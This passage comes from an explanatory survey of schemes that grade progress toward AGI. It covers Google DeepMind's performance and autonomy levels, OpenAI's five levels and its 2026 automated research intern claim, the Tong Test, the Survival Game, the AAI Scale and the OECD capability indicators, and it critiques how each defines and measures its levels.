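Nobody is skilled at most of the things that people do for a living, so a general system that matched the median lawyer at law, the median chemist at chemistry and the median translator in dozens of languages would be far more capable than any individual. On the grid, it could still be only Competent AGI (Level 2). Legg's definition, which requires only the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, is at the same level. Which tasks count toward Level 2 is an open question. The level is consistent with Legg's definition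 if the benchmark consists of everyday tasks that one ordinary adult can do, but it is a much higher bar if the benchmark consists of professional tasks that take a whole workforce.

The paper also has no general rule for who counts as a skilled adult. For legal research, law students might count, or only practising lawyers. Including the students lowers the median and makes the Competent level easier to reach.

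Morris and colleagues did not always follow their own definition. They rated DALL-E 2 as Expert because it made better images than most people can draw, but the grid requires a comparison with skilled artists. They did not rate it higher partly because it drew hands with the wrong number of fingers. They added that it might be only Competent in practice, because most users found it hard to write good prompts, the text instructions that tell the system what to draw. Its level could thus depend on who was using it, and might have changed again if the raters had compared it with illustrators.

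### Only two columns

Morris and colleagues defined generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given performance. That range can be any size, but their grid has only two columns for it, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) criticised this two-way split and proposed five levels of generality. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" stage between narrow and general, and places the language models of the time between broad and general.

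The criticism is fair, because a program's level can drop when it gains abilities. A program that is Expert at thirty accounting tasks is Expert Narrow AI, at Level 3. If its developers extend it to hundreds of other tasks, at most of which it is no better than an unskilled person, at some point it becomes general and its level drops to 1, although it is still as good at accounting and can do much more. Level numbers can therefore be compared only within a column, and "Level 3" without the word "narrow" or "general" is close to meaningless.

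Adding columns between Narrow and General would make the jump between them smaller, but each column would need its own boundary. Another solution would be to report how many tasks a system performs at each level, which is close to what Morris and colleagues wanted model cards to include. They left open how many tasks a system must master for "a given level of generality", so the scheme could have more than two such levels.

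Some psychologists object to the idea of generality itself. Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence", because different problems need different abilities, and these can conflict. For example, young children learn quickly and flexibly but are poor at long-term planning. This objection is weaker against DeepMind's grid than against a single intelligence score, because the grid doesn't depend on one underlying ability explaining performance on every task. A system with hundreds of separate skills could still qualify as general. Gopnik's point is still a reason to doubt that a system will move up the levels evenly across tasks, since getting better at one task may make it worse at another.

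### The bottom of the ladder

The two lowest levels are defined differently from the rest. Level 0 covers systems that don't use AI, however well they perform. A pocket calculator is at Level 0 because it isn't AI, even though it beats everyone at arithmetic, and Mechanical Turk is there because people do the work. Moving from Level 0 to Level 1 means starting to use AI, which could make performance better or worse.

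Level 1 (Emerging) compares a system with an unskilled human, while Levels 2 to 4 compare it with skilled ones. Level 1 is therefore demanding for tasks that unskilled people do very well, such as understanding everyday conversation. Almost any translation program would reach it for Finnish, which unskilled people can't translate at all.

An AI system that does worse than an unskilled human has no level on the grid, because it falls short of Level 1 (Emerging) and Level 0 is only for things that aren't AI. This gap is easy to overlook when discussing the best chatbots, but it matters to anyone using the grid to trace progress from the earliest language models. A system at the 30th percentile of skilled adults may be much better than an unskilled person and still not be Competent, so it presumably counts as Emerging. Level 1 would then cover everything from a beginner's performance to that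 of a nearly average professional.

### How DeepMind has used the levels since

In an April post about safety, Google DeepMind (2025) presented the levels as its "approach to AGI", useful for comparing systems and assessing risks. The paper it announced, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), focuses on Level 4 systems, which match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah and colleagues renamed this level from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional AGI", which they thought described it better, and Morris and colleagues adopted the new name in their 2025 update.

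Shah and colleagues chose Level 4 only "for illustrative purposes". They explained that different harms depend on different abilities, so no single level marks where the risks appear. Google (2025) announced the same paper but used a lower definition of AGI, as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". That is much closer to Competent AGI, and someone who read only the announcement could easily have thought the safety plan was about systems two levels below Level 4.

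DeepMind's researchers have since added other ways to describe progress. In the podcast episode *The arrival of AGI*, Legg used the terms "minimal AGI" and "full AGI" instead of the levels he had helped write. Burnell and colleagues, including Morris and Legg, called the 2023 levels a "first step" and proposed measuring ten cognitive abilities separately. They compare systems with a broad sample of adults, not with people who have a particular skill, so a percentile in their framework can't be converted directly into a level on the grid. They illustrated the framework with three hypothetical systems and did not assign a level to any existing model.

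## OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI's five levels sort AI systems by the kind of work they can do, from holding a conversation to doing the work of an organisation. The company presented them to its employees at a meeting on 9 July 2024, eight months after Google DeepMind published its grid. OpenAI planned to show them to investors and other outsiders later, according to PYMNTS, but Bloomberg reported them two days after the meeting, citing an OpenAI spokesperson. The public learned about the levels from journalists, who had five names and a few lines of definition, whereas DeepMind had explained its choices in a long paper.

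### The version employees saw

Bloomberg reproduced an OpenAI document that briefly describes each level, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) repeats those descriptions. Other accounts of Bloomberg's report, including those in PYMNTS and Quartz, describe some levels slightly more fully.

| Level | Name | Short description | Fuller wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | AI with conversational language | Can interact with people in conversation |
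| 2 | Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Does basic problem-solving tasks as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools |
| 3 | Agents | Systems that can take actions | Can spend several days acting on a user's behalf |
| 4 | Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Can develop innovations |
| 5 | Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | None |

OpenAI's leaders told employees that the company was at Level 1 but "on the cusp" of Level 2. According to Quartz, they also demonstrated a research project using the GPT-4 model that they believed showed human-like reasoning. Executives and other senior leaders had drawn up the levels and could still change them after hearing from employees, investors and the board.

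The five levels are defined by different kinds of criteria. Level 2 is defined by the difficulty of the problems a system can solve, Level 3 by how long and how independently it can work, Level 4 by the result it produces, and Level 5 by the scale at which it operates. A program that spends a week rebooking flights fits the Level 3 description of an agent, even if it can't solve any problem that someone with a doctorate would find hard. Anyone rating it has to decide whether Level 3 also requires Level 2, which depends partly on whether capabilities arrive in the order listed.

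OpenAI built some autonomy into Level 3, because a system that works for several days must make many decisions that its user hasn't approved, even if the user chose the goal. Morris and colleagues at DeepMind put autonomy in a table separate from their levels. Axios was therefore only partly right when it remarked that neither company's levels mentioned AI that acts on its own initiative.

The list also leaves out AGI, although OpenAI designed it to track progress toward AGI. In *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, Goldman (2024) wondered whether the company would claim AGI at Level 4, Level 5 or an unannounced Level 6, and where superintelligence would go. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter doesn't match any one level. Agents that outperformed people at most economically valuable work would meet it at Level 3. But a system that could do all the work of one small translation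 agency might arguably be at Level 5 and still not meet the definition, because it could be useless at most other jobs.

Goldman suspected that the vagueness suited OpenAI, since being almost at Level 2 made the company look neither behind its rivals nor alarmingly far ahead. Axios complained that "human-level problem solving" may be as hard to define as AGI itself.

### The paper OpenAI didn't publish

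In June 2025 Kylie Robison reported in WIRED that OpenAI had written but not released a paper called "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities". A draft from September 2024 defined Level 1 by a beginner's performance and Level 2 by tasks that take a trained expert an hour. It avoided adopting a single definition of AGI.

The paper seemed nearly finished by late 2024. OpenAI had hired a copy editor and prepared visuals for a blog post announcing it, according to the summary of WIRED's report in eDiscovery Today's *Definition of Artificial General Intelligence Key to OpenAI & Microsoft Rift* (2025). People familiar with the paper give different reasons why it went no further. Several anonymous sources told WIRED that people inside OpenAI had cited the company's partnership with Microsoft as one reason to wait. The companies' contract limited Microsoft's access to OpenAI's future technology once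 OpenAI's board declared AGI. That clause seems to have ended in April 2026, according to Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026).

The sources thought the paper's specific claims about future capabilities could make it harder for OpenAI to declare that it has achieved AGI. This is plausible, because a company that has publicly rated a system at Level 2 of five will have trouble persuading people that the same system is AGI.

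Lindsay McCallum, an OpenAI spokesperson, denied the story, telling WIRED it was "not accurate to suggest we held off" to protect the partnership. Another anonymous source said the paper hadn't met OpenAI's technical standards. The copy editor's involvement suggests that somebody thought the text was good enough, but papers can fail late reviews. OpenAI could also have had both technical and commercial doubts, and the reports don't establish which mattered more.

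### Kinds of work and lengths of task

The labels that employees saw describe kinds of work, but the unpublished draft, judging by its first two levels, appears to grade systems by the difficulty and length of the tasks they can handle. Its Level 1 resembles DeepMind's Emerging level. Its Level 2 has no close match on DeepMind's grid, which doesn't measure how long a task would take a person.

The two versions can give the same system different levels. A model that answers hard physics questions in a minute but loses track of longer tasks is a good candidate for Level 2 (Reasoner) in the employees' version, but it would miss Level 2 in the draft if it couldn't finish an hour's work. A model that reliably does an hour of a trained bookkeeper's routine work might reach Level 2 in the draft but not in the employees' version.

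Level 3 of the employees' version also gives a duration, several days, but this is how long the system works, while the hour in the draft is how long a human expert would need. The two durations can't go on the same scale, because a fast system might finish an expert's week of work in ten minutes and a slow one might spend several days on an expert's hour of work.

### What an outsider would need

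In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) argues that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three choices unstated: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. An outsider using the employees' version would have to make such choices at every level.

- **Chatbots:** A program with a few hundred stock replies can hold a conversation of sorts. The description sets no minimum quality or range of subjects.
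- **Reasoners:** The person with a doctorate has no tools, but the definition doesn't settle whether the AI may search the web or run code. Even without tools, a language model has absorbed more text than any scholar could read, so the comparison may be lopsided. It also matters whether a chemist is solving chemistry problems or legal ones.
- **Agents:** A system that emails a hotel, waits three days for the answer and then books a room has acted for several days. The rater needs to know how much work the system must do in that time, and how often its user may step in.
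- **Innovators:** Search engines and spreadsheets already aid in invention. "Develop innovations" sounds much more demanding, but then someone has to judge what counts as an innovation and how much of it came from the AI.
- **Organizations:** A bakery with three employees and an airline are both organisations. Both also need physical work done, which the description neither requires nor excludes.

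The draft's standard of an hour of expert work would be easier to check. An outside rater could hire trained accountants, time them on a set of tax returns and give the same returns to the system. The rater would still have to choose the experts, as with DeepMind's skilled adults, because a newly qualified accountant may need three hours for a return that takes a veteran one hour. The rater would also have to set a success rate. A system that completes 60% of the hour-long tasks reaches Level 2 if the rater requires 50%, but not if the rater requires the 90% an employer might expect.

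Better definitions would not remove the assessor's conflict of interest. Aguilera Briones argues that a definition is not wrong just because its author profits from the verdict, but it is less independent. At the July 2024 meeting, OpenAI's leaders rated their own company on levels that they had written and could revise.

### An intern by 2026 and a researcher by 2028

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI set two goals, each defined by a job and a date instead of a level. Asked in a livestream when AGI would arrive, chief executive Sam Altman said the term had become "hugely overloaded". TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* (2025) reported that the company would aim for a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 and define what that meant "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI".

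The nearer goal was an automated AI research intern by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs. In a post reproduced in Kellogg's *automated research* (2025), Altman called both goals internal and warned, "We may totally fail." Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) reports that at the livestream he had called the intern "plausible" by the deadline. The Decoder reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the intern should significantly speed up human research and the 2028 system should run research projects independently.

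Unlike a level with no date, a goal with a deadline can be publicly missed, but it still needs a definition. Human interns range from students who need help with every step to doctoral candidates who could write a paper alone, and Altman didn't specify in his post which kind OpenAI meant. In 2026, Noam Brown, a senior researcher at the company, told The Information that he would choose its GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks.

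On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defined a research intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI didn't connect the intern to any of the five levels in the announcement.

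### What OpenAI measured

The figure that attracted most attention was 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in OpenAI's research organisation, as of mid-August. Before June, the agents' total running time had been below the humans' working time. The figure measures how long the agents run, not what they produce, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, described it as more than three days of "research output" for each human day. A single agent running day and night would log three eight-hour workdays every day, even if it only repeated a failed experiment. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, also cautioned that readers may misinterpret the number.

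Researchers were also using agents more. The median researcher used them only modestly at the start of the year, but by mid-August was using more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but agents weren't the only reason, because the company's supply of computing had also grown a great deal.

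OpenAI's data on task success are closer to what its definition requires. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a human would probably need. Success rates generally rose between January and July in several of these groups. The analysis covered only tasks whose outcome the classifier could determine, which may favour work with clear answers. Some of the improvement may also have come from researchers getting better at choosing and describing tasks for agents, rather than from better models.

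The agents still often needed help with longer tasks. In more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, a person had stepped in at least once. The definition allows such help, since an intern works under human direction. But four to eight hours is at most one working day, and the definition includes tasks of a few days. The figures OpenAI discussed in its text therefore support the claim about well-defined tasks better than the claim about multi-day ones.

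OpenAI also acknowledged that its measurements were preliminary and missed some agent use, and that it counted anyone in the research organisation as a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure. It expected research as a whole to speed up less than the individual measurements might suggest, because the work that agents can't do becomes the bottleneck. In 2025, Pachocki had said the intern would significantly accelerate research. The 2026 report gives only indirect evidence of that, along with a common impression among OpenAI's staff that the agents were making a meaningful difference.

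OpenAI also reported "strong progress" toward the automated researcher due in March 2028, which would have to do more of the planning that people still do. The company sorted agents' output by type of research work. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January. By August, technical help and experiment monitoring had grown noticeably, but high-level planning was still a tiny share. That share is weak evidence of how far away the 2028 goal is, because it measures how much text agents produce, and a decision to abandon a line of research can take one sentence.

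## Level schemes from China, other developers, academics and the OECD

Google DeepMind's grid and OpenAI's five levels get most of the attention, but several other groups have published their own schemes. Some try to fill gaps in those two, such as how to classify a system that is excellent in one field and mediocre in the rest. Others start instead from the abilities of small children or the number of wrong guesses a system makes.

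### Expert in one field, adequate in the rest

In *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion*, Kaiyan Zhang, Biqing Qi and Bowen Zhou, of Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed a category called "specialized generalist". A system in this category outperforms 90 percent of skilled adults in at least one field and is no worse than an unskilled person at nearly everything else. They placed the category in a "broad" column that they added to DeepMind's grid. On the original grid, an accounting program can drop from Level 3 to Level 1 when its developers teach it hundreds of new tasks, but in the broad column those new abilities would count in its favour.

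The category has three stages:

1. Emerging: the system reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults in one field, with the general ability of an unskilled person.
2. Competent: it can handle about 20 percent of the typical tasks of life and work, and matches the median skilled adult across a broad range of tasks.
3. Expert: it reaches the 90th percentile on about 90 percent of tasks, and its general ability lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles.

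DeepMind's Expert AGI comes next. The 20 percent comes from the Pareto principle, a rule of thumb that a fifth of the causes produce four-fifths of the effects. Zhang, Qi and Zhou reasoned that a fifth of all skills would be enough for 80 percent of typical situations, but gave no evidence that skills work this way. They also left it unclear whether the system must be expert or just competent at that fifth. The third stage is hard to tell apart from Expert AGI, because a system at the 90th percentile on 90 percent of tasks might already qualify under DeepMind's looser rules.

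In 2024 their table listed two medical systems, Medprompt and Med-Gemini, as examples of the first stage, but the text described such systems as only close to it and in need of more thorough testing. The scheme also serves as advice to developers, because Zhang, Qi and Zhou thought that mastering one valuable field first would bring benefits sooner than improving at everything at once.

### Rating a machine by a child's age

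The Tong Test, developed by researchers at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) and elsewhere, takes its name from the Chinese character for "general". In *The Tong Test*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2024) argued that no fixed list of tasks can show that a system is general. They reasoned that if a hundred tasks aren't enough, a hundred and one can't be either. This reasoning is flawed, since it would also prove that no number of grains makes a heap. They concede that testers have to settle for a sample of tasks. Still, the argument led them to a sensible design, in which software generates new household scenes for each test so that developers can't prepare a system for the exact questions.

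The test has five levels for each of five abilities: vision, language, reasoning, movement and learning. A sixth scale covers values, from survival needs at the bottom to the interests of the group at the top. The hardest task a system can complete on each scale sets its level there, so each system gets six numbers. Cleaning a table, for example, might require level 2 in vision and values but level 3 in movement and reasoning.

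The examiner tests values by giving the system no clear goal and watching what it does. In one scenario, a cup is dangerously close to the edge of a table, and moving it is supposed to show that the system values safety. However, the system might move the cup only because its developers trained it to do so. Peng and colleagues did not count the language models of the time as AGI, because they dealt only with language and did not set their own tasks.

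BIGAI's *General Testing*, the test's website, matches the levels to stages of childhood, such as ages three to four and five to six. In *人类智能启发的通用人工智能发展阶段测试* (an article on testing AGI's stages of development, again led by Yujia Peng), 彭, 何 and colleagues (2026) surveyed parents about 124 behaviours to find out which tasks belong to which age, and used 333 of the replies. They then gave four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, control of a simulated child in a virtual home and set them eight tasks, such as packing a suitcase, choosing a present and solving a jigsaw puzzle.

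Six-year-olds averaged more than 50 points out of 100 on every task. Some models did about as well at packing the suitcase, but they scored much lower on the other tasks, and worst at building with blocks, solving the puzzle and cleaning a room. The article calls this first stage "general" and adds two later ones, "specialized" for expertise in a field and "applied" for dependable use in industry. It has no test results for either later stage.

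The comparison with children is weaker than it looks. The children's scores came mainly from their parents' opinions, while researchers graded what the models did. The researchers had also removed tasks that are easy for machines, such as counting to ten. That is reasonable, since a pocket calculator can count, but the remaining tasks were ones that six-year-olds were likely to do better than the models, so the models' lower scores don't give them a mental age.

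AI scores on BIGAI's own leaderboards depend heavily on the choice of test. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads the household-task leaderboard with only 24.53 points. On another, which uses software-generated tasks in unfamiliar rooms, OpenAI's o3 scores 67.70 and people score 74.74. Both models date from 2025, so neither result is a good guide to the best systems of late 2026.

### A Beijing standard with scores instead of levels

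BIGAI also helped draft *家庭环境通用人工智能视觉心智能力测试规范* (2026), an official local standard from Beijing's market regulator (北京市市场监督管理局) that specifies how to test AGI's visual understanding in the home. The other drafters included Peking University, Alibaba and iFlytek. The standard took effect in September 2026. It defines AGI as AI that learns and generalises efficiently, and that can respond to a changing environment by setting and completing tasks nobody defined in advance.

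The standard has no levels. Its score for generalising across tasks is

T = μ − λσ

where μ is the system's average accuracy over several kinds of task and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how uneven the accuracies are. The tester chooses λ, the size of the penalty for unevenness, usually between 0.5 and 2. In the standard's worked example, with λ set to 1, an unnamed model averages about 0.30 on the same eight household tasks but scores 0.172 after the penalty. The children's results in the same example would give about 0.55. If the tester chose 2 for λ, the model's score would fall to 0.045, so two scores are comparable only if both testers used the same penalty.

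### Counting wrong guesses

Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error*, wanted levels that would not depend on comparisons with people, partly because such comparisons stop being useful once AI outperforms everyone. Their "Survival Game", developed at Tsinghua and Renmin universities, counts the wrong answers a system gives before it finds the right one. Over many questions, this count has an average and a variance, which measures how widely it is spread. They determine the level:

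- **Limited:** the average and the variance are both infinite. The system is doing little better than trying every possibility.
- **Capable:** the average is finite but the variance is infinite. The system can solve the task, but now and then it needs an enormous number of attempts.
- **Autonomous:** both are finite, so the system reliably finds the answer after an affordable number of attempts.

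Zhan and colleagues treat the effort of blindly trying every possible answer as infinite, although no real question has infinitely many. In practice, they classify a system by how quickly the probability of *x* failures shrinks as *x* grows. The system is Limited if the probability shrinks more slowly than 1/x², Capable if it shrinks at a rate between 1/x² and 1/x³, and Autonomous if it shrinks faster than 1/x³.

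These cut-offs follow from how the average is calculated, which is by multiplying each number of failures, *x*, by its probability and adding up the results. If the probability shrinks like 1/x², the sum behaves like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which grows without limit. The variance depends on x² instead of *x*, so it is finite only if the probability shrinks faster than 1/x³.

The first test was recognising handwritten digits. A simple linear program was rated Limited, a basic neural network Capable, and a network designed for images close to Autonomous. The order is plausible, but with only ten digits to choose from, no program can fail more than nine times, so every average is finite. The levels here therefore describe the slope of a curve through a few points, rather than whether an average is infinite.

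Most of the systems for harder work in vision, search, recommendation and language were at the Limited level. The language models, which included versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, came closest to Capable in programming. But the researchers tested them by taking text written by a person and counting how many words the model rated as more likely than the one the person used next. A model that preferred a good synonym was therefore counted as failing at least once. The method also relies on human writing, although the test was meant to work without people.

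The models did better at competition mathematics than at primary-school sums, probably because of how they were tested. For the school problems, a model had to predict the final number. The competition answers were mostly worked solutions, and the model was given the human's solution up to each word before having to predict the next. The two tasks were too different to support Zhan and colleagues' conclusion that the models could "hardly perform basic addition and subtraction".

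They also projected that a model would need 10²⁶ parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to be Autonomous at general language tasks, and that it would take 70 years for hardware to support a model that large. This forecast is about guessing a particular writer's next word, so it gives little idea of when AI will do whole jobs reliably.

### Self-improvement at the top

*How Far Are We From AGI* (2024), by Feng, Jin and colleagues, most of them at the University of Illinois, defines three levels. Level 1, "embryonic AGI", matches or beats people on particular benchmarks and can assist them. Level 2, "superhuman AGI", can fully replace people in real-world tasks. Level 3, "ultimate AGI", can take a vague goal and keep improving itself without human help. Feng and colleagues thought Level 3 might be impossible.

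The scheme's example is a programming assistant. At Level 1, it offers code that the user has to check and often send back. At Level 2, it also writes the tests and supervises the release. At Level 3, a single personal assistant directs several such specialists, working from very general instructions.

Their table lists 17 requirements, of which Level 1 systems must meet three, Level 2 systems ten and Level 3 systems all 17. The requirements include fast and stable service, following a user's preferences, and empathy. A rater would have to decide how to classify a system that could replace most office workers but was slow or lacked empathy. The table also reserves creativity for Level 3, whereas the text allows that Level 2 systems might have it.

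Feng and colleagues placed GPT-4 at Level 1 and thought very few systems had reached Level 2, except in specialised areas such as the board game Go. They use "superhuman" for a system that could replace a human worker, which it could do without being better than the best one. DeepMind uses the term for a system that is better than all humans.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, also put self-improvement last in the three stages of AI he described at the company's Apsara conference in September 2025. He said AI first learns from people, then assists them by acting in the world, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. He placed the AI of the time in the second stage. The stages describe periods in AI's development, and Wu gave no test for assigning individual models to them.

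### A threshold in every family

In Chojecki (2025), in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, the entry rule is much more exact. Chojecki groups tests into families, such as reasoning, memory, tool use and social interaction. Each family contains several batteries, or sets of tests. A system π reaches level ℓ of his Autonomous AI (AAI) Scale if

F(π, f) ≥ θ(f, ℓ) for every family f.

Here θ(f, ℓ) is the score that level ℓ requires in family f, and F(π, f) is the system's *lowest* score on any battery in that family when it uses a fixed amount of resources. The system must also stay above θ(f, ℓ) when testers make limited changes to the tests or their surroundings.

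Suppose a level requires at least 0.7 in both reasoning and memory. A system scores 0.95 and 0.72 on two reasoning batteries, so its reasoning score is the lower of the two, 0.72, which meets the requirement. It scores 0.9 and 0.4 on two memory batteries, so its memory score is 0.4 and it misses the level, even though its average over all four batteries is above 0.74. A high score on another memory battery or in another family can't make up for the low one.

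This rule stops developers from hiding a serious weakness behind a high average. It also gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the batteries, because adding a battery can never raise a system's level, and a single faulty test could keep every system from reaching a level.

The scale runs from AAI-0, for narrow systems that need supervision at every step, through assistants with moderate autonomy at AAI-2, to AAI-4, which Chojecki labels "AGI". An AAI-4 system must keep improving itself on many different test batteries. Chojecki measures this by κ, the rate at which the system's score rises, which must be above zero. But scores on his tasks can't exceed 1, so a system with perfect scores can't improve and its κ is zero. The top level therefore only makes sense if the tests keep getting harder. Chojecki gave no numerical thresholds for the levels and rated no existing system.

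### The OECD's nine scales

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, released its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. They are meant to help governments understand what AI can do without having to interpret benchmark scores. The indicators rate AI on nine separate scales and give no overall level. Three scales concern seeing and acting in the physical world: vision, handling objects and robotic intelligence. The other six cover language, creativity, social interaction, problem solving, memory and learning, and metacognition, which the OECD groups with critical thinking.

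Each scale has five levels of increasing difficulty. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as the retrieval behind Google Search, and level 5 covers every aspect of the corresponding human ability. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales. Another 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. The experts used good tests where they existed, along with competitions and studies of individual systems. They relied more on their own judgement in areas without good tests, including much of social interaction and creativity.

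The rating on each scale is the highest level at which AI performs robustly and reliably. It describes the state of the art, and any one system may lack some of the abilities involved. The OECD fixed the published ratings in November 2024. On four of the scales, OECD experts judged AI as follows:

- **Language:** the most advanced language models were roughly at level 3. Apple's Siri was at level 2.
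- **Social interaction:** GPT-4o was at level 2, and so was Sony's robot dog AIBO. GPT-4o had the better social memory, while AIBO had a body and a basic identity.
- **Problem solving:** language models could handle problems described in everyday words, which is a level 3 ability, but the kinds of problem they could solve were closer to level 1. Older planning software was at level 2.
- **Creativity:** AI could produce work that was valuable (level 1), novel (level 2) and surprising (level 3), although the same chapter adds that most generative systems struggle to surprise.

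GPT-4o and AIBO share a level despite having almost opposite strengths, so systems at the same level on a single scale can still differ greatly. The language scale combines six things, including how many languages a system handles and how it learns. Its level 4 requires continuous learning, so a model that wrote superbly in two hundred languages but learned nothing after training might not reach it. The OECD acknowledges another inconsistency, that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts.

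The OECD describes Level 5 on all nine scales as a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence. This again sets a threshold in every family, and it is stricter than DeepMind's because it includes working with objects and robots. The OECD also drafted a scale for consciousness but left it out of the release and published it only in its technical report.

The OECD planned its first update for the beginning of 2026, followed by regular surveys of experts. The November 2024 ratings are two years old, so anyone quoting one should give its date. A later OECD paper uses the scales to compare AI's levels with those that different occupations require, and finds the smallest gaps in routine information processing and administrative work.

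### Choosing between the schemes

| Scheme | Number of scales | What it compares systems with | Abilities beyond intellectual tasks | Systems placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized generalist stages | One | Skilled and unskilled people | None required | Medical language models near the first stage (2024) |
| Tong Test | Six | Tasks of rising complexity, matched to children's ages | Movement, social behaviour, values | Four models below six-year-olds on most household tasks (2026) |
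| Survival Game | One for each task | Number of failed attempts | None required | Most systems Limited (2025) |
| Feng and colleagues' levels | One | Human performance, then independence from people | Self-improvement, empathy, following human values | GPT-4 at Level 1 (2024) |
| AAI Scale | One, with a threshold in every family | Required test scores | Self-improvement at the top; social ability if testers include it | None (2025) |
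| OECD indicators | Nine | Tasks of rising difficulty, up to full human ability | Robotics, social interaction | Language 3, social interaction 2, creativity up to 3 (November 2024) |

The OECD's separate scales are probably the most useful for a government planning its schools or an employer deciding which work to automate, because a single level wouldn't show that AI writes well but misreads social situations. The specialized generalist stages suit a company with one demanding use, such as diagnosis, provided it runs its own tests, because the scheme doesn't include any. The Tong Test is the obvious choice for household robots.

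People can agree on what a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because only some schemes require physical abilities. Software that did every office job as well as the best professionals could pass through all the specialized generalist stages, which cover only non-physical work. It would not meet the OECD's benchmark until it, or a robot it controlled, could also handle objects like a person.

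The schemes divide in a similar way on self-improvement. If people still had to develop its next version, the same software could not rise above Level 2 of Feng and colleagues' scheme or reach AAI-4. Parts of the specialized generalist stages and the OECD's scales require learning, but neither scheme requires a system to build its successor.

Scales that compare AI systems with people are easy to understand, but they can't measure progress beyond their top level. OECD scales stop at level 5, although the OECD has considered adding levels for things no human can do. Counting failures has no such limit, since a system can always make fewer mistakes on harder problems, but someone still has to choose the problems and decide which answers are right.

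## Rating what a system can do apart from how independently it is used

A level on Google DeepMind's grid describes what a system can do, regardless of how independently it is used. Morris and colleagues define six levels of autonomy in a separate table. A full rating therefore has two parts, such as "Competent AGI, used as a consultant".

### DeepMind's six autonomy levels

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | Capability levels that make it likely |
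|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The human does everything | Sketching with pencil on paper | None needed |
| 1: Tool | The human controls the task and hands routine parts to the AI | Checking grammar | Competent Narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a human calls on it | Summarising a set of documents | Expert Narrow AI, Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | Human and AI settle goals and tasks together as equals | Training with a chess program that analyses the games | Expert Narrow AI, Competent AGI |
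| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and the human gives guidance or does parts of the task | Using AI to advance scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | A personal assistant that runs by itself (none in 2023) | Virtuoso AGI, ASI |

"Expert" is Level 3 on the performance scale but Level 4 on the autonomy scale, so a rating needs to include the name of the scale.

Morris and colleagues described capability as "unlocking" autonomy. The last column gives their predictions of when people would successfully adopt each arrangement. Narrow systems tend to need a higher performance level than general ones for the same role, because general systems perform better at some tasks than others. An Emerging AGI is probably Competent or even Expert at a few tasks, and people can consult it about those.

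A system capable of a high level of autonomy doesn't have to be used that way. Morris and colleagues pointed out that even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, people may want one that can't, to teach a learner, hold a driving test or enjoy the drive. They expected that in many settings designers would choose less autonomy than a system could support, often for safety.

The two tables are not fully independent. Morris and colleagues thought autonomy Levels 3 to 5 might work well only if the system had metacognitive skills, such as knowing when to ask for help. Their Level 5 also assumes a system that acts as people would want without constant supervision. An unreliable program left running unsupervised over a weekend doesn't fit that description or any other row. The autonomy table is therefore more useful for choosing a sensible arrangement than for recording a reckless one.

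### Naming the user's role

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy separately from capability, as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user. Their five levels are named for the user's role. To show that the levels don't depend on ability, they use the same model and tools at every level and make the same request, for help understanding generative AI's effect on the US economy.

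- **L1, operator:** The user plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms and summarises reports when the user wants it to.
- **L2, collaborator:** They share a plan and divide the work. The user can take over the agent's part at any time.
- **L3, consultant:** The agent plans and does the research, but regularly seeks the user's advice. The user can request changes but may not be able to take over.
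- **L4, approver:** The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants approval for something consequential.
- **L5, observer:** The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read its logs and switch it off, and nothing else.

The consultant at L3 is the human, but in DeepMind's table it is the AI. The L4 label "approver" can also mislead, because the user at that level approves only a few important actions. An agent that needs permission for every step is at the bottom of this scale.

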